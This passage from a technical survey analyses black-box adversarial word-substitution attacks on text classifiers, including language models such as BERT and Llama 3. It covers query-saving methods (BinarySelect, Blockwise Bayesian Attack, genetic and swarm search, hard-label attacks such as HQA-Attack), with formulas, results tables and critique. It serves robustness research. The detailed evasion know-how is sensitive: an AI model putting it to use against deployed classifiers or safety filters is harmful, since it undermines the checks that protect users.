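Ghosh and Rusert then built two attacks that both use WordNet synonyms and change at most 15 words, and differ only in how they choose which words to change. In their abstract, they cite the result for BERT on Yelp, where halving cut the average number of queries from 222 to 150 but left BERT's accuracy about five points higher. That is the attack's smallest loss of effectiveness among the ten combinations of victim model and long-text dataset. On IMDB, halving cut the queries against BERT from 317 to 173, but BERT's accuracy under attack was 70.0% instead of 54.4%, so the success rate fell from 44% to 28%.

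The number of queries that halving saves depends on how many words the attack may change. Belde and colleagues varied this limit for DistilBERT on IMDB. Each cell gives the success rate and the average number of queries over all texts, including those where the attack failed.

| Words the attack may change | Ranking by single deletion | BinarySelect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18%, 238 | 13%, 48 |
| 5 | 27%, 247 | 17%, 66 |
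| 15 | 56%, 279 | 37%, 141 |
| No limit | 99%, 433 | 98%, 504 |

The second and third rows are the most relevant to an attacker with about 100 queries. Halving gives such an attacker a chance of success between a sixth and a third, while the full ranking gives none. Without limits on queries or changes, the full ranking uses fewer queries and succeeds slightly more often.

An attacker can combine the two methods by halving the text when it needs few changes and ranking its words when it needs many. Ghosh and Rusert simulated an attacker who knows the number of changes in advance. Using BinarySelect for texts that need at most 30 changes lowered the average from 407 queries to 341 without reducing the success rate. A real attacker doesn't know that number, and when Ghosh and Rusert used the victim model's confidence on the original text as a guide instead, the average rose to about 420 queries,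 which is worse than ranking every text.

### Hybrid and Dynamic Select

Belde and colleagues tried to combine the two methods within each text. Their Hybrid Select splits the text into $N$ pieces instead of two, and keeps splitting the piece whose deletion lowers the score most. Once a piece is shorter than 10% of the text, it deletes the words in that piece one at a time. With 200 words and $N = 3$, three rounds of splitting take nine queries and leave a piece of about seven words, and deleting each of those brings the total to 16. BinarySelect also uses 16 queries to find its first word, but Hybrid Select gives the attacker separate scores for seven words.

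A sentence-level version first splits the text at sentence boundaries, so that no deletion leaves half a sentence behind. For each text length, Dynamic Select uses the value of $N$ that needed the fewest queries on a separate set of texts. An attacker would also need queries for that tuning.

The experiments used four datasets and six victim models. These were DistilBERT, DeBERTa and four models built to generate text (GPT-2, GPT-Neo, T5 and Llama 3). The table shows the average number of queries on IMDB, with $N = 3$ for the sentence-level version.

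| Victim | Ranking by single deletion | BinarySelect | Sentence-level Hybrid | Hybrid's saving over ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 425 | 484 | 362 | 14.8% |
| DeBERTa | 303 | 372 | 302 | 0.3% |
| GPT-2 | 593 | 652 | 443 | 25.3% |
| GPT-Neo | 462 | 583 | 445 | 3.7% |
| T5 | 412 | 480 | 368 | 10.7% |
| Llama 3 | 430 | 547 | 454 | −5.6% |

Hybrid barely changed the success rates, except against GPT-2, where the rate rose from 90% to 98%. Against DistilBERT, the rate fell from 99% to 98%, and the share of words changed rose from 7% to 9%. The averages cover only successful attacks, which makes little difference for DistilBERT but leaves about three in ten reviews out of the DeBERTa figures.

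The abstract claims a reduction of up to 25.82%, and the introduction illustrates it with a fall from BinarySelect's 484 queries to Hybrid's 362. That is a reduction of 25.2%, but the plain ranking used 425 queries, and the reduction from that is 14.8%. Averaged over the six victims in the table, Hybrid uses 23% fewer queries than BinarySelect and 8% fewer than the plain ranking. The comparison with the plain ranking is the one that matters here, because with no limit on changed words, BinarySelect needed more queries than the plain ranking against every victim.

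On shorter texts, the best version is Hybrid without the sentence step. Against DistilBERT on news stories, it needed 138 queries, compared with 153 for the plain ranking and 164 for the sentence-level attack. On one-sentence film reviews, it cut the average from 50 queries to 38.

Even the 362 queries used against DistilBERT far exceed a budget of 100. By then, finding a word to replace takes few queries, and most are used to try synonyms. These attacks use a rejected synonym's score once and then discard it, whereas the Blockwise Bayesian Attack fits a model to every score it has received.

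### When greedy choice is provably good

All of these attacks are greedy. In *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018) studied when greedy search works well. They proved, by a reduction from the subset sum problem, that finding the best set of changes is NP-hard in general. Greedy search can still come close if the changes have diminishing returns.

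Let $f(S)$ be the highest score for the wrong class that the attacker can reach by changing only words at the positions in $S$. Adding a position to $S$ can never lower $f$, because the attacker may leave that word alone. The function is submodular, meaning that returns diminish, if, for any set $A$ contained in a larger set $B$, and any position $i$ outside both,

$$f(A \cup \{i\}) - f(A) \;\ge\; f(B \cup \{i\}) - f(B).$$

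A classical theorem then gives a bound for an attacker who may change $m$ positions and always adds the one that raises $f$ most. The total rise is at least $1 - 1/e$, about 63%, of the largest rise that any $m$ positions could give.

To prove this, let $R$ be the gap between the current score and the best achievable one at any stage. Adding all $m$ positions in the best set would close the gap. Because returns diminish, their separate gains from the current state add up to at least $R$, so at least one of them gains $R/m$ or more. The greedy step gains at least as much, which leaves a gap of at most $(1 - 1/m)R$. After $m$ steps, the gap is at most $(1 - 1/m)^m$ of the original, which is always below $1/e$. For five changes, this bound is $0.8^5$, or about 33%.

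This guarantee is limited in two ways. First, it applies to the rise in the wrong class's score, but the attacker needs the label to flip. If the best five changes would raise that score by 0.50 and the label flips after a rise of 0.40, greedy search is guaranteed a rise of only 0.34. Second, it assumes that the attacker re-evaluates every position before each change. TextFooler, PWWS and BERT-Attack fix their order at the start, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

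Few classifiers are known to meet the condition. Lei and colleagues proved it for two kinds of network. The first is a convolutional network, which slides filters over short windows of words and keeps each filter's strongest response. Returns diminish in this network because a change adds nothing if another change has already produced a stronger response. But the proof requires windows that don't overlap, no negative weights in the last layer, no final conversion of scores into probabilities, and replacements that never weaken a filter's response. The second is a recurrent network whose memory is a single number, with positive weights and an activation function that flattens out as its input grows. This proof doesn't cover the recurrent network in their experiments, which had 512 hidden units.

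Negation shows how the condition can fail. Take a restaurant review that contains "not bad", which the victim correctly classifies as positive. The attacker may change "not" to "hardly" and "bad" to "awful". Suppose the victim has often seen "hardly bad" and "not awful" in training, but never "hardly awful", and falls back on the negative sense of "awful". The probabilities of "positive" might be these:

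| | "bad" | "awful" |
|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| "hardly" | 0.82 | 0.30 |

A greedy attack replaces "not" with "hardly", which raises the score, so it restores "not". It then replaces "bad" with "awful", which also raises the score, so it restores "bad". It never queries the one combination that works. Allowing the attacker to change "bad" adds nothing to $f$ when "not" is fixed, but adds 0.50 when "not" may also change, which is the opposite of diminishing returns.

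Lei and colleagues' own attack picks up to five words at a time and tests their replacements together. It fooled a convolutional network on 45.4% of news articles, against 28.4% for a greedy attack that changes one word at a time, when both had the same candidate replacements and could change up to 20% of the words. On Yelp reviews, the figures were 55.9% and 45.0%. Random noise in the victim's scores may explain part of the gap, since it can hide the effect of a single word. The attack also picks the words using the victim's gradients, which a black-box attacker can't see. Testing every combination for five words, each kept or replaced with one of four substitutes, would take that attacker 3,125 queries.

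## The Blockwise Bayesian Attack, which learns from every query

A greedy attack tests words more or less one at a time, so it can miss two changes that work only together, such as "hardly awful" for "not bad". Older attacks that search combinations take thousands of queries per text. The Blockwise Bayesian Attack (BBA), which Lee and colleagues published in 2022, usually needs a few hundred. It fits a statistical model to the scores the victim has returned and uses that model to choose which texts to try next.

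### Searching with a population

Alzantot and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered texts and combines the better ones. Their version works as follows:

1. Make 60 copies of the original text and change one word in each.
2. Stop if the victim misclassifies any of them.
3. Keep the text with the highest score for the wrong class. Replace the other 59 with "children", each of which takes every word at random from one of two parents. Texts with higher scores are more likely to become parents.
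4. Change one more word in each child and return to step 2, for at most 20 generations.

The attack picks a random word to change and finds up to eight near-synonyms for it. A language model narrows these to the four that best fit the context, and the attack queries the victim with each. This takes about 60 × 4 = 240 queries per generation, or 4,800 over 20 generations.

On IMDB reviews of up to 100 words, the attack succeeded 97% of the time and changed 14.7% of the words. Repeatedly making the same kind of change to a single text succeeded only 52% of the time and changed 19% of the words. But the single text was limited to 20 changes, which take only about 80 queries, so the experiment doesn't show that keeping a population of texts is the best way to use several thousand queries.

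Zang and colleagues used particle swarm optimisation, in which each of 60 "particles" is an altered text. In each round, a particle may copy some words from the best text it has been so far, and then some from the best text any particle has found. Over the search, the probability of the first step falls from 80% to 20% and that of the second rises from 20% to 80%, so the particles spread out early and converge late. A particle may also change one more word at random. The probability of this is 80% if a tenth of its words differ from the original, and zero if half do.

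The swarm succeeded on 96.2% of IMDB reviews against BERT with WordNet candidates, compared with 92.9% for the genetic algorithm and 73.0% for a greedy search. WordNet gives a safer comparison than HowNet because the genetic algorithm's HowNet results are identical to the swarm's word-vector results, which looks like a copying error.

The swarm needs even more queries than the genetic algorithm. In the version Yoo and colleagues tested, the algorithm randomly changes a particle by generating every possible one-word change and sampling one. For a 100-word text with four substitutes per word, this takes 400 queries per particle and 24,000 per round.

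Yoo and colleagues also found that the genetic algorithm is rarely worth the extra queries. Against BERT on Yelp reviews, with candidates from counter-fitted vectors, it succeeded 37.6% of the time and used 5,098 queries per success, while full greedy search succeeded slightly more often and used 810. Across all their tests, the swarm used on average 6.3 times as many queries as beam search (excluding one extreme case), and its success rate was only 1.2% higher. They recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two, and ranking words for texts longer than a few sentences.

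Researchers still use genetic search. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) compares a genetic attack, GAversary, with BAE, a greedy attack that takes its candidate words from BERT. On short film reviews, GAversary cut BERT's accuracy from 84.2% to 19.5%, while BAE cut it to 36.5%. But GAversary used more than twice as many queries (133 against 63) and changed more of the words (20.7% against 13.7%). It also places no limits on part of speech or semantic similarity, which probably explains some of its lead. Its altered reviews can be ungrammatical, and one contains the phrase "cascade over per screen effortlessly".

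### Predicting the score of a text before trying it

BBA uses a surrogate called a Gaussian process to make predictions about new texts before querying the victim, whereas a population search uses past scores only to decide which texts to keep. For any text in the search space, the surrogate gives a predicted margin (the highest wrong-class score minus the true-class score) and a standard deviation that shows how uncertain the prediction is. The attack succeeds when the actual margin reaches zero.

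The predictions rest on the assumption that similar texts have similar margins. A function called a kernel defines what counts as similar. For two texts $s$ and $s'$ with words $w_i$ and $w'_i$ at position $i$, Lee and colleagues use

$$K(s, s') = \sigma_f^2 \prod_{i} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\mathbf{1}[w_i \ne w'_i]}{\beta_i}\right).$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[w_i \ne w'_i]$ is 1 if the words differ and 0 if they match, and $\sigma_f^2$ sets how widely margins vary overall. Each position has its own length-scale $\beta_i$. If two texts differ at a position with length-scale 1, their similarity is multiplied by $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$. At a position with length-scale 10, the factor is $e^{-0.1} \approx 0.90$. If the texts differ at both positions, the two factors multiply to about 0.33. Changing the word at a position with a short length-scale can therefore greatly alter the margin.

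After a single query, the prediction is simple. Let $\eta$ be the average margin the surrogate assumes before seeing any data, $\hat y$ the margin the victim returned, and $k$ the product of the similarity factors between the queried text and a new one. If we ignore noise, the new text's predicted margin and variance are

$$\mu = \eta + k(\hat y - \eta), \qquad \sigma^2 = \sigma_f^2\,(1 - k^2).$$

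For example, suppose $\eta$ is −0.60, $\sigma_f$ is 0.20, and the queried text had a margin of −0.20. A new text that differs only at the position with length-scale 10 has a predicted margin of −0.24, with a standard deviation of 0.09. If it differs only at the position with length-scale 1, the prediction is −0.45, with a standard deviation of 0.19. The second prediction is closer to the initial average and less certain, because the attacker can infer less about that text from the old query.

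With more queries, the surrogate combines all the observed margins and gives more weight to those from similar texts.

The attack learns the length-scales $\beta_i$ from its queries, so the attacker doesn't have to choose them. Lee and colleagues start with a prior under which $1/\beta_i$ averages 0.5, and after each batch of queries the attack adjusts the values to make the observed margins more probable. If two texts differ only at position 12 and get very different margins, $\beta_{12}$ tends to shrink. The attack therefore learns which words matter from queries it makes anyway, whereas TextFooler uses one extra query per word to find out.

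The kernel checks only whether two words are the same. It treats "horrific" and "horrifying" as no more alike than any other two candidates for that position, so a good result with one doesn't make the other look more promising than the rest.

### Choosing the next four queries

The text with the highest predicted margin isn't always the best one to query, because a less certain prediction may leave more room for a large gain. BBA ranks texts by expected improvement,

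$$\mathrm{EI}(s') = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(g(s') - g^*,\, 0)\big],$$

where $g(s')$ is the uncertain margin of text $s'$ and $g^*$ is the best margin so far. Suppose $g^*$ is −0.20. A text with a predicted margin of −0.22 and a standard deviation of 0.02 has an expected improvement of about 0.002. For a text with a prediction of −0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.15, it is about 0.023. The attack prefers the second text, although its predicted margin is lower.

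BBA calculates expected improvement for texts that differ from the best one so far at a single position. It keeps the 100 texts with the highest values and sends the victim four of them at a time, which saves time if the victim can process them together. The top four may be near-copies of each other, so the attack picks the best one and then adds texts that make the batch as varied as possible, as measured by the determinant of its covariance matrix. For two texts with the same variance $v$ and correlation $\rho$, the determinant is $v^2(1-\rho^2)$, which is $0.19v^2$ when the correlation is 0.90 and $0.86v^2$ when it is 0.37.

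Lee and colleagues tested this rule on news stories with WordNet candidates, without the final stage that removes unnecessary changes. Against a recurrent network, varied batches succeeded 83.2% of the time with 86 queries. Taking the top four texts succeeded 74.3% of the time with 127 queries, and choosing one text at a time succeeded 73.5% of the time, also with 127. The advantage of batches over single queries is surprising, since a single query can use everything learned from the one before. Perhaps the variety kept the search from settling too early on one group of words. Against BERT, the three methods' success rates were much closer, at 77.4%, 75.9% and 76.1%.

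Each of these steps changes only one word of the best text, so the attack could still get stuck on "not bad" from the earlier example, where changing either word alone made things worse for the attacker. BBA can escape because it starts with some random texts, in which many words may change at once. If each word has one substitute and the attack picks either version with equal probability, a random text has a 25% chance of containing "hardly awful". The chance that at least one of five random texts contains it is 76%.

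### Forty words at a time

A long text has too many combinations for the surrogate to cover with a few hundred queries. BBA therefore divides the text into blocks of 40 consecutive words and searches one block at a time, leaving the others unchanged. It ranks the blocks by deleting each one and measuring how much the margin changes. For a 200-word review, this takes five deletions instead of TextFooler's 200. On later passes through the text, it ranks the blocks by the sum of $1/\beta_i$ over their positions, which takes no queries.

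Each block's query budget equals the number of substitutes in it. A block of 40 words with four substitutes each gets 160 queries, as many as a greedy attack would use to try every substitute there once. BBA can use these queries to try combinations of substitutes, and can change the same word again later. But two words that need to change together may fall in different blocks, and the attack then has no random texts that vary both.

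Dividing the text also limits the computation. Fitting a Gaussian process to $n$ queries requires inverting an $n \times n$ matrix, which takes time proportional to $n^3$. When BBA returns to a block, it uses only past queries made while searching that block, and no more of them than the block's budget. It picks the first at random, then repeatedly adds the text that differs most from its nearest neighbour among those already chosen, so the sample covers the search space with little repetition.

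With this limit, the time to fit the surrogate to a block doesn't depend on the total number of queries, though selecting the sample still takes time proportional to that total. Between passes, the attack also fits one surrogate to the samples from all the blocks, which takes time that grows with the cube of the number of blocks.

The extra computation is worth it when the victim model is large. Against XLNet-large, a BERT-like language model larger than standard BERT, BBA found misclassified Yelp reviews in less time than the greedy attack PWWS. Its time advantage would be smaller against a small victim that responds almost instantly.

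### Removing unnecessary changes

The main search does not take the number of changes into account, and its random texts may contain many. Once BBA has a misclassified text, it looks for one closer to the original. It draws 300 random texts that are within two changes of the current text and at least two changes closer to the original. BBA uses the surrogate to pick the most promising of these, then searches that text's neighbours for the next queries. Whenever the victim misclassifies a closer text, BBA continues from there. It stops after a set number of queries without progress, and Lee and colleagues varied this number from 20 to 200.

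This stage can use most of the queries. Against BERT, on short film reviews with WordNet candidates, BBA averaged 25 queries for the main search and 94 in total. On news stories, it averaged 124 for the main search and 217 in total. An attacker who accepts a heavily altered text could therefore succeed with far fewer queries than the published totals.

Lee and colleagues show the trade-off most clearly in a test on proteins, where they varied the block size. The last two columns give the average number of queries and the share of amino acids changed.

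| Block size | Success rate | Main search only | With changes removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.6% | 186, 3.5% | 428, 1.7% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 107, 6.2% | 272, 2.1% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 105, 9.3% | 293, 2.3% |
| 80 | 100.0% | 57, 25.1% | 403, 2.6% |

With large blocks, the attack finds a misclassified protein quickly but changes many amino acids, and undoing those changes takes hundreds of queries. The attack needs the fewest queries in total with blocks of 10.

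### Results against BERT

Lee and colleagues compared BBA with each rival on the rival's own candidate sets, as Yoo and colleagues had asked researchers to do. Because TextFooler's sets change as it alters the text, Lee and colleagues froze them at the start for both attacks. This hardly affected TextFooler's results. They attacked 500 texts from each dataset. Each cell gives the success rate, the share of words changed and the average number of queries, including failed attacks.

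| Texts and candidates | Rival | Rival's result | BBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| News stories, WordNet | PWWS | 57.1%, 18.3%, 367 | 77.4%, 17.8%, 217 |
| News stories, word vectors | TextFooler | 84.7%, 24.9%, 346 | 96.0%, 18.9%, 154 |
| News stories, HowNet | Particle swarm | 67.2%, 21.2%, 65,860 | 70.8%, 15.5%, 5,176 |
| Short film reviews, WordNet | PWWS | 82.0%, 15.0%, 143 | 88.3%, 14.6%, 94 |
| IMDB reviews, WordNet | PWWS | 97.6%, 4.5%, 1,672 | 99.6%, 4.1%, 449 |
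| IMDB reviews, word vectors | TextFooler | 99.1%, 8.6%, 712 | 99.6%, 6.1%, 339 |
| IMDB reviews, HowNet | Particle swarm | 100.0%, 3.8%, 113,343 | 100.0%, 3.3%, 352 |

BBA does better on every measure in every row, except for success rate in the last row, where both attacks succeeded on every review. On the 262 news stories where both BBA and PWWS succeeded, BBA used 154 queries and PWWS used 311, so the saving doesn't come from a few very easy or very hard stories.

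The advantage varies a lot, though, and is largest against strong victim models on which greedy attacks often fail. Against BERT-large on Yelp reviews, TextFooler succeeded 68.8% of the time with 924 queries, while BBA succeeded 93.9% of the time with 548. On IMDB reviews, where TextFooler already succeeded 97.2% of the time against the same model, BBA cut the queries only from 660 to 559. In a task where the classifier judges whether a sentence answers a question, BBA cut them from 172 to 157 against standard BERT.

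BBA used 5,176 queries on news stories with HowNet candidates, but only 352 on the much longer IMDB reviews. Failures probably explain most of the gap. BBA succeeded on every IMDB review it attacked but failed on 29% of the news stories, and with HowNet's large candidate sets, each failure can use thousands of queries before the attack stops.

The comparisons with the particle swarm exaggerate BBA's advantage over an attacker's real alternatives, because an attacker with a limited query budget would never choose the swarm. In the slides for their conference talk, Lee and colleagues compare BBA's 283 queries on Yelp reviews with the swarm's 86,611. The closest rival on long reviews was LSH, which ranks words with the help of an attention model trained on a different dataset. BBA used 27% to 46% fewer queries than LSH and had a slightly higher success rate. Lee and colleagues didn't test beam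 search or full greedy search, although Yoo and colleagues had found that both do well on short texts. With HowNet candidates against BERT, full greedy search succeeded on 78.6% of short film reviews with 214 queries per success, while the swarm succeeded on 82.4% with 2,039.

The size of BBA's advantage also depends partly on how many unsuccessful queries its final stage allows before stopping. On Yelp reviews with WordNet candidates, the limit was 200 in the comparison with PWWS, and BBA used 486 queries in total and changed 7.4% of the words. In the comparison with LSH, the limit was 50, and BBA used 271 queries and changed 8.8% of the words. BBA used fewer queries and changed fewer words than the other attack in both comparisons.

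### Proteins

Lee and colleagues also attacked three protein classifiers, whose inputs are sequences of 411 amino acids on average. One predicts whether the protein is an enzyme, another assigns it to one of six main enzyme classes, and the third assigns it to one of 65 subclasses. All three are recurrent networks with accuracies between 92.4% and 96.0%. The attack was compared only with a version of TextFooler that used the same candidate sets.

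| Classifier | TextFooler | BBA |
|---|---|---|
| Enzyme or not | 83.8%, 3.2%, 619 | 99.8%, 2.9%, 285 |
| Six main classes | 85.8%, 3.0%, 584 | 99.8%, 2.3%, 293 |
| 65 subclasses | 89.6%, 2.5%, 538 | 100.0%, 2.0%, 231 |

Much of BBA's saving in queries comes from its ranking step. TextFooler ranks amino acids by deleting each one in turn, which takes about 411 of its 619 queries and leaves about 208 for trying replacements. BBA ranks only 21 blocks. A greedy attack whose ranking took fewer queries might therefore come close to BBA's query count, but that wouldn't explain BBA's much higher success rate. Even with blocks of two, where it can hardly search combinations within a block, BBA succeeded 94.6% of the time on the six main classes, compared with 85.8% for TextFooler. Going back to positions it has already changed may help BBA as much as testing several at once.

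It is much less certain whether the altered proteins would still do the same job. The candidate sets rely on the average effects of exchanging amino acids, and an exchange can have a very different effect in a particular protein. In one example, BBA made a classifier label a non-enzyme as an enzyme by changing three amino acids. One change replaced isoleucine, which repels water, with arginine, which carries an electric charge. Lee and colleagues didn't make any of the altered proteins to check whether they still did the same job.

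### Does the surrogate do the work?

Lee and colleagues tested different batch rules, block sizes and settings for the final stage, but never replaced the surrogate's choices with random ones. Without that test, we can't tell how much of BBA's success comes from the Gaussian process and how much from random texts, low-query ranking and repeated passes.

Some evidence suggests that random choice works well on short texts. *BufferSearch* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2023) notes that an earlier attack based on random sampling needed few queries but failed on long documents such as IMDB reviews. BBA's random texts may therefore be a large part of why it needs only 25 queries for a short film review. The surrogate probably matters more for long texts, where a random text is less likely to contain the right changes.

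The surrogate also needs scores, because a run of identical labels contains no variation from which to learn the length-scales.

### Learning from one text to the next

BBA starts from scratch on each new text, even after attacking many similar ones. BufferSearch, an attack by Lv and colleagues, records how much each replacement lowered the true class's score in earlier texts. When a word recurs, the attack ranks its replacements by average effect and compares them with the one at a rank the attacker has chosen. It queries only those that did significantly better under Welch's t-test. If a word has 20 replacements and the attacker chooses the sixth best for comparison, the attack makes at most five queries for that word instead of 20.

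This reduced the number of queries by 32.6% on average, with success rates close to those of the greedy attacks Lv and colleagues compared it with. BufferSearch still ranks words by deleting them one at a time, so it can't help an attacker whose budget runs out during the ranking. It may also never retry a good replacement that did badly in its first few texts. Lv and colleagues didn't compare BufferSearch with BBA. They wrote that Bayesian attacks on images would be hard to extend to text, although Lee and colleagues had published BBA, which is a Bayesian attack on text, a year earlier.

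*Minimizing Queries* (2025) extends the idea for sentiment classifiers by using a dictionary of effective substitutions built from earlier data. The attack averaged 27.49 queries and succeeded 99.70% of the time. Like the good-word lists for spam filters, the dictionary lets the attacker do much of the work before attacking any particular text.

BBA's Gaussian process predicts the same margin for every text until the first reply arrives. *Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Optimization Guided by a Function Prior* (2024), which deals with inputs other than text, instead uses the loss of a substitute model that the attacker can query freely as its initial prediction. The search's performance guarantee gets weaker as the substitute's loss differs more from the victim's, so the method adjusts how much weight to give the substitute as replies come in. In text, a similar starting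 point could suggest which words matter before the attacker queries the victim.

*Exploiting Class Probabilities for Black-box Sentence-level Attacks* (2024) models the altered texts rather than the victim's scores. It draws 20 rewritten versions of a sentence from a probability distribution, queries the victim with each, and uses the returned probabilities to improve the distribution. It repeats this for up to 50 rounds, so one text may need 1,000 queries, which is close to TextFooler's average on IMDB reviews and more than twice what BBA needed there.

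## Attacks that see only the label and start from a heavily altered text

TextFooler and BBA both depend on scores. An attacker who sees only labels and starts from the original text can't tell which words matter. The attack in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) avoids this problem by first replacing words at random until the victim model misclassifies the text. It then moves back towards the original, keeping only changes that leave the label wrong. Many later hard-label attacks on text use the same two stages.

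In the second stage, the attacker can measure progress by the text's semantic similarity to the original. Calculating this doesn't involve the victim model, so the attacker needs queries only to confirm that the label is still wrong.

For the first stage, Maheshwary and colleagues pick 30% of the positions at random and visit them one by one. At each position, the attack replaces the word with a random one of its 50 nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted vectors, provided it has the same part of speech, and queries the victim. It stops as soon as the label flips. In *HQA-Attack*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how much a random start alters the text. Against a convolutional network, it changed 31% of the words in IMDB reviews and 43% in news stories, and the average semantic similarity to the original was only 0.35 and 0.31 respectively.

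### Putting the original words back

The simplest way to repair such a text is to restore original words. Maheshwary and colleagues try each restoration separately and discard those that bring back the correct label. They sort the rest by how similar the resulting text is to the original, then restore the words in that order, stopping just before the label would become correct. If the random start changed 60 words, reaching it took up to 60 queries. Testing each restoration takes another 60, and restoring the words in order takes up to 60 more.

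Restoring original words undoes most of the changes made by the random start. Against BERT on IMDB reviews, the random start changed 20.1% of the words, and restoring words reduced that to 6.0%. A genetic search then reduced it to 3.1%.

Restoring words one at a time can still leave more changes than necessary. Suppose the label flips when the effects of the changes add up to at least 10, and the random start makes changes with effects of 4, 3, 2 and 6, in that order. The label flips only at the last change, when the total reaches 15. If the change with an effect of 4 reduces similarity the most, the attack undoes it first, which leaves a total of 11. Undoing any of the other three would then bring back the correct label, so the attack ends with three changes, although the two with effects of 6 and 4 would have been enough.

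### A genetic search for closer synonyms

The genetic search by Maheshwary and colleagues looks for better replacements at the positions that are still changed. It resembles the earlier genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues, but it selects texts for their similarity to the original because it has no scores. It keeps a population of up to 30 misclassified texts. To improve a text, it picks a changed position and tries the original word there. If that brings back the correct label, it queries the victim with every candidate replacement and keeps the misclassified version closest to the original. Like the earlier attack, it combines pairs of texts.

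With 50 candidates, improving one position can take 51 queries. The search does this once for every changed word to build its first population, so a text with 20 changed words may use about 1,000 queries before the first generation. *TextLeak* (Hu and Zhan, 2024) reports that its hard-label attack, which searches first for a promising region and then within it, averaged about 368 queries. That was 5.25% of the number used by a population-based attack, apparently the one by Maheshwary and colleagues, which would have averaged about 7,000.

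With this many queries, the genetic attack cut BERT's accuracy on IMDB to 1.1% and changed about half as many words as TextFooler, which sees the model's scores and cut accuracy to 13.6%. The comparison favours the genetic attack, though, because TextFooler rejects candidates that lower similarity too much, while the genetic attack only discards results with more than 25% of the words changed.

### Directions in the space of word vectors

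TextHoaxer, by Ye and colleagues, saves queries by keeping one text instead of a population. It describes the changes to that text as a matrix $P$ with one row per word. Row $p_i$ is the vector of the replacement at position $i$ minus the vector of the original word, so it is zero if the word is unchanged. The attack tries to minimise

$$-\lambda_1\,\mathrm{sim}(s, s') + \lambda_2 \sum_i \lVert p_i \rVert^2 + \lambda_3 \sum_i |\gamma_i|$$

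while the label stays wrong. The first term rewards similarity between the original text $s$ and the altered text $s'$, and the second penalises replacements whose vectors are far from the original word's. In the third term, $\gamma_i$ is the magnitude of the change at position $i$, and the penalty pushes small changes to zero, which restores the original word. Ye and colleagues set $\lambda_1$ to 1 and the other two weights to 0.1.

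To improve $P$, the attack adds a small random shift to every row and finds the candidate word nearest to each shifted vector. It puts these words into the original text, largest changes first, until the label flips. The attack then moves $P$ in the direction of the shift if the new text is more similar to the original than the current text is, and in the opposite direction if it is less similar. One random shift gives a very rough estimate of the best direction, since a 20-word text with 300 numbers per word has 6,000 dimensions.

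With 1,000 queries against BERT on short film reviews, TextHoaxer changed 11.9% of the words, compared with 14.5% for the genetic attack. Average similarity to the original was 0.67 for TextHoaxer and 0.63 for the genetic attack, but the two had the same average rank when people ranked the results of six attacks by closeness to the original.

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *LeapAttack*, object that random directions lead to only some of the available words. Their attack tests real candidates instead. It first restores original words until the text is close to the decision boundary. At each position $j$ that is still changed, it then samples $k$ candidates and queries the victim with each. Let $d_l$ be the vector from the current word to candidate $l$. The reply $\mu_l$ is $+1$ if the label stays wrong and $-1$ if it becomes correct, and $\bar\mu$ is the average reply. The estimated direction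 is

$$g_j = \frac{1}{k-1} \sum_{l=1}^{k} (\mu_l - \bar\mu)\, d_l.$$

For example, suppose word vectors have two dimensions and the attack tests three candidates, at $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-1,0)$ from the current word. The first two keep the label wrong (a reply of +1) and the third makes it correct (−1). The average reply is 1/3, so the weights are 2/3, 2/3 and −4/3, and the estimate is $(1, 1/3)$. The attack then picks the candidate whose direction from the current word is closest to the estimate.

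Moving in this direction takes the text further into the wrong class, which makes room for restoring more words in the next round. If all $k$ replies are the same, every weight is zero and the queries at that position give no direction, so the attack has to start near the boundary. The number of queries grows with the number of changed words. With five samples per word and 20 changed words, one round takes 100 queries in addition to those for restoring words.

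Better use of real candidates didn't reliably produce better texts. In tests by Liu and colleagues with 1,000 queries against BERT, LeapAttack changed slightly fewer words than TextHoaxer in IMDB reviews (5.0% against 5.2%), but more in short film reviews (14.6% against 11.9%).

### HQA-Attack

HQA-Attack, by Liu and colleagues, re-ranks the remaining changed words after each restoration by how much restoring each would improve similarity. It tries them in that order until it can restore one and keep the label wrong, and stops only when it can't restore any. The older method ranks the words only once and stops at the first failure, even if it could still restore a word further down the list. HQA-Attack uses about one query per restored word in the best case and $n(n+1)/2$ queries for $n$ changed words in the worst case, or 210 for 20 words.

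It then looks for better synonyms at the positions that are still changed:

1. Query the victim with five random candidates, and keep the misclassified text that is most similar to the original. Its new word is the "transition word".
2. Sample five synonyms of the transition word and calculate how much each would raise or lower similarity. This takes no queries.
3. Average the directions from the transition word to these synonyms, with positive weights for those that raise similarity and negative weights for those that lower it.
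4. Choose the candidate that lies closest to this average direction and keeps the label wrong.

With 1,000 queries against BERT, HQA-Attack changed 11.0% of the words in news stories, while TextHoaxer changed 15.8%, LeapAttack 16.1% and the genetic attack 17.8%. On short film reviews, the share of words it changed was only 0.8 percentage points lower than TextHoaxer's. On Yahoo questions and answers, it changed more words than TextHoaxer against both T5 (10.4% vs. 7.7%) and DeBERTa (10.1% vs. 9.4%).

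Liu and colleagues also tested the attack with each part removed in turn. The table shows the share of words the attack changed when targeting a convolutional network. Without guided synonyms, the attack restores words and then picks any replacement that keeps the label wrong.

| Texts | Random start only | Without restoring words | Without guided synonyms | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 39.2% | 12.6% | 11.7% | 11.2% |
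| News stories | 43.5% | 16.5% | 11.3% | 8.8% |
| Yelp reviews | 38.6% | 19.3% | 7.9% | 6.3% |
| IMDB reviews | 31.0% | 17.2% | 3.9% | 3.3% |

On long reviews, nearly all the improvement comes from restoring original words. The search for a good direction, the most elaborate part of the attack, adds less than one percentage point of improvement on IMDB and helps most on news stories.

### LBA and its test before each query

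In the example with four changes, all of these restoring methods could get stuck because they don't change a word again after restoring it. Guo and colleagues designed LBA ("Low-query Budget hard-label Attack") to avoid this. LBA can change any position from the starting text again, even after restoring it. Starting from the changes worth 6, 3 and 2, it could bring back the change worth 4 and then undo those worth 3 and 2, which leaves two changes with a total of 10.

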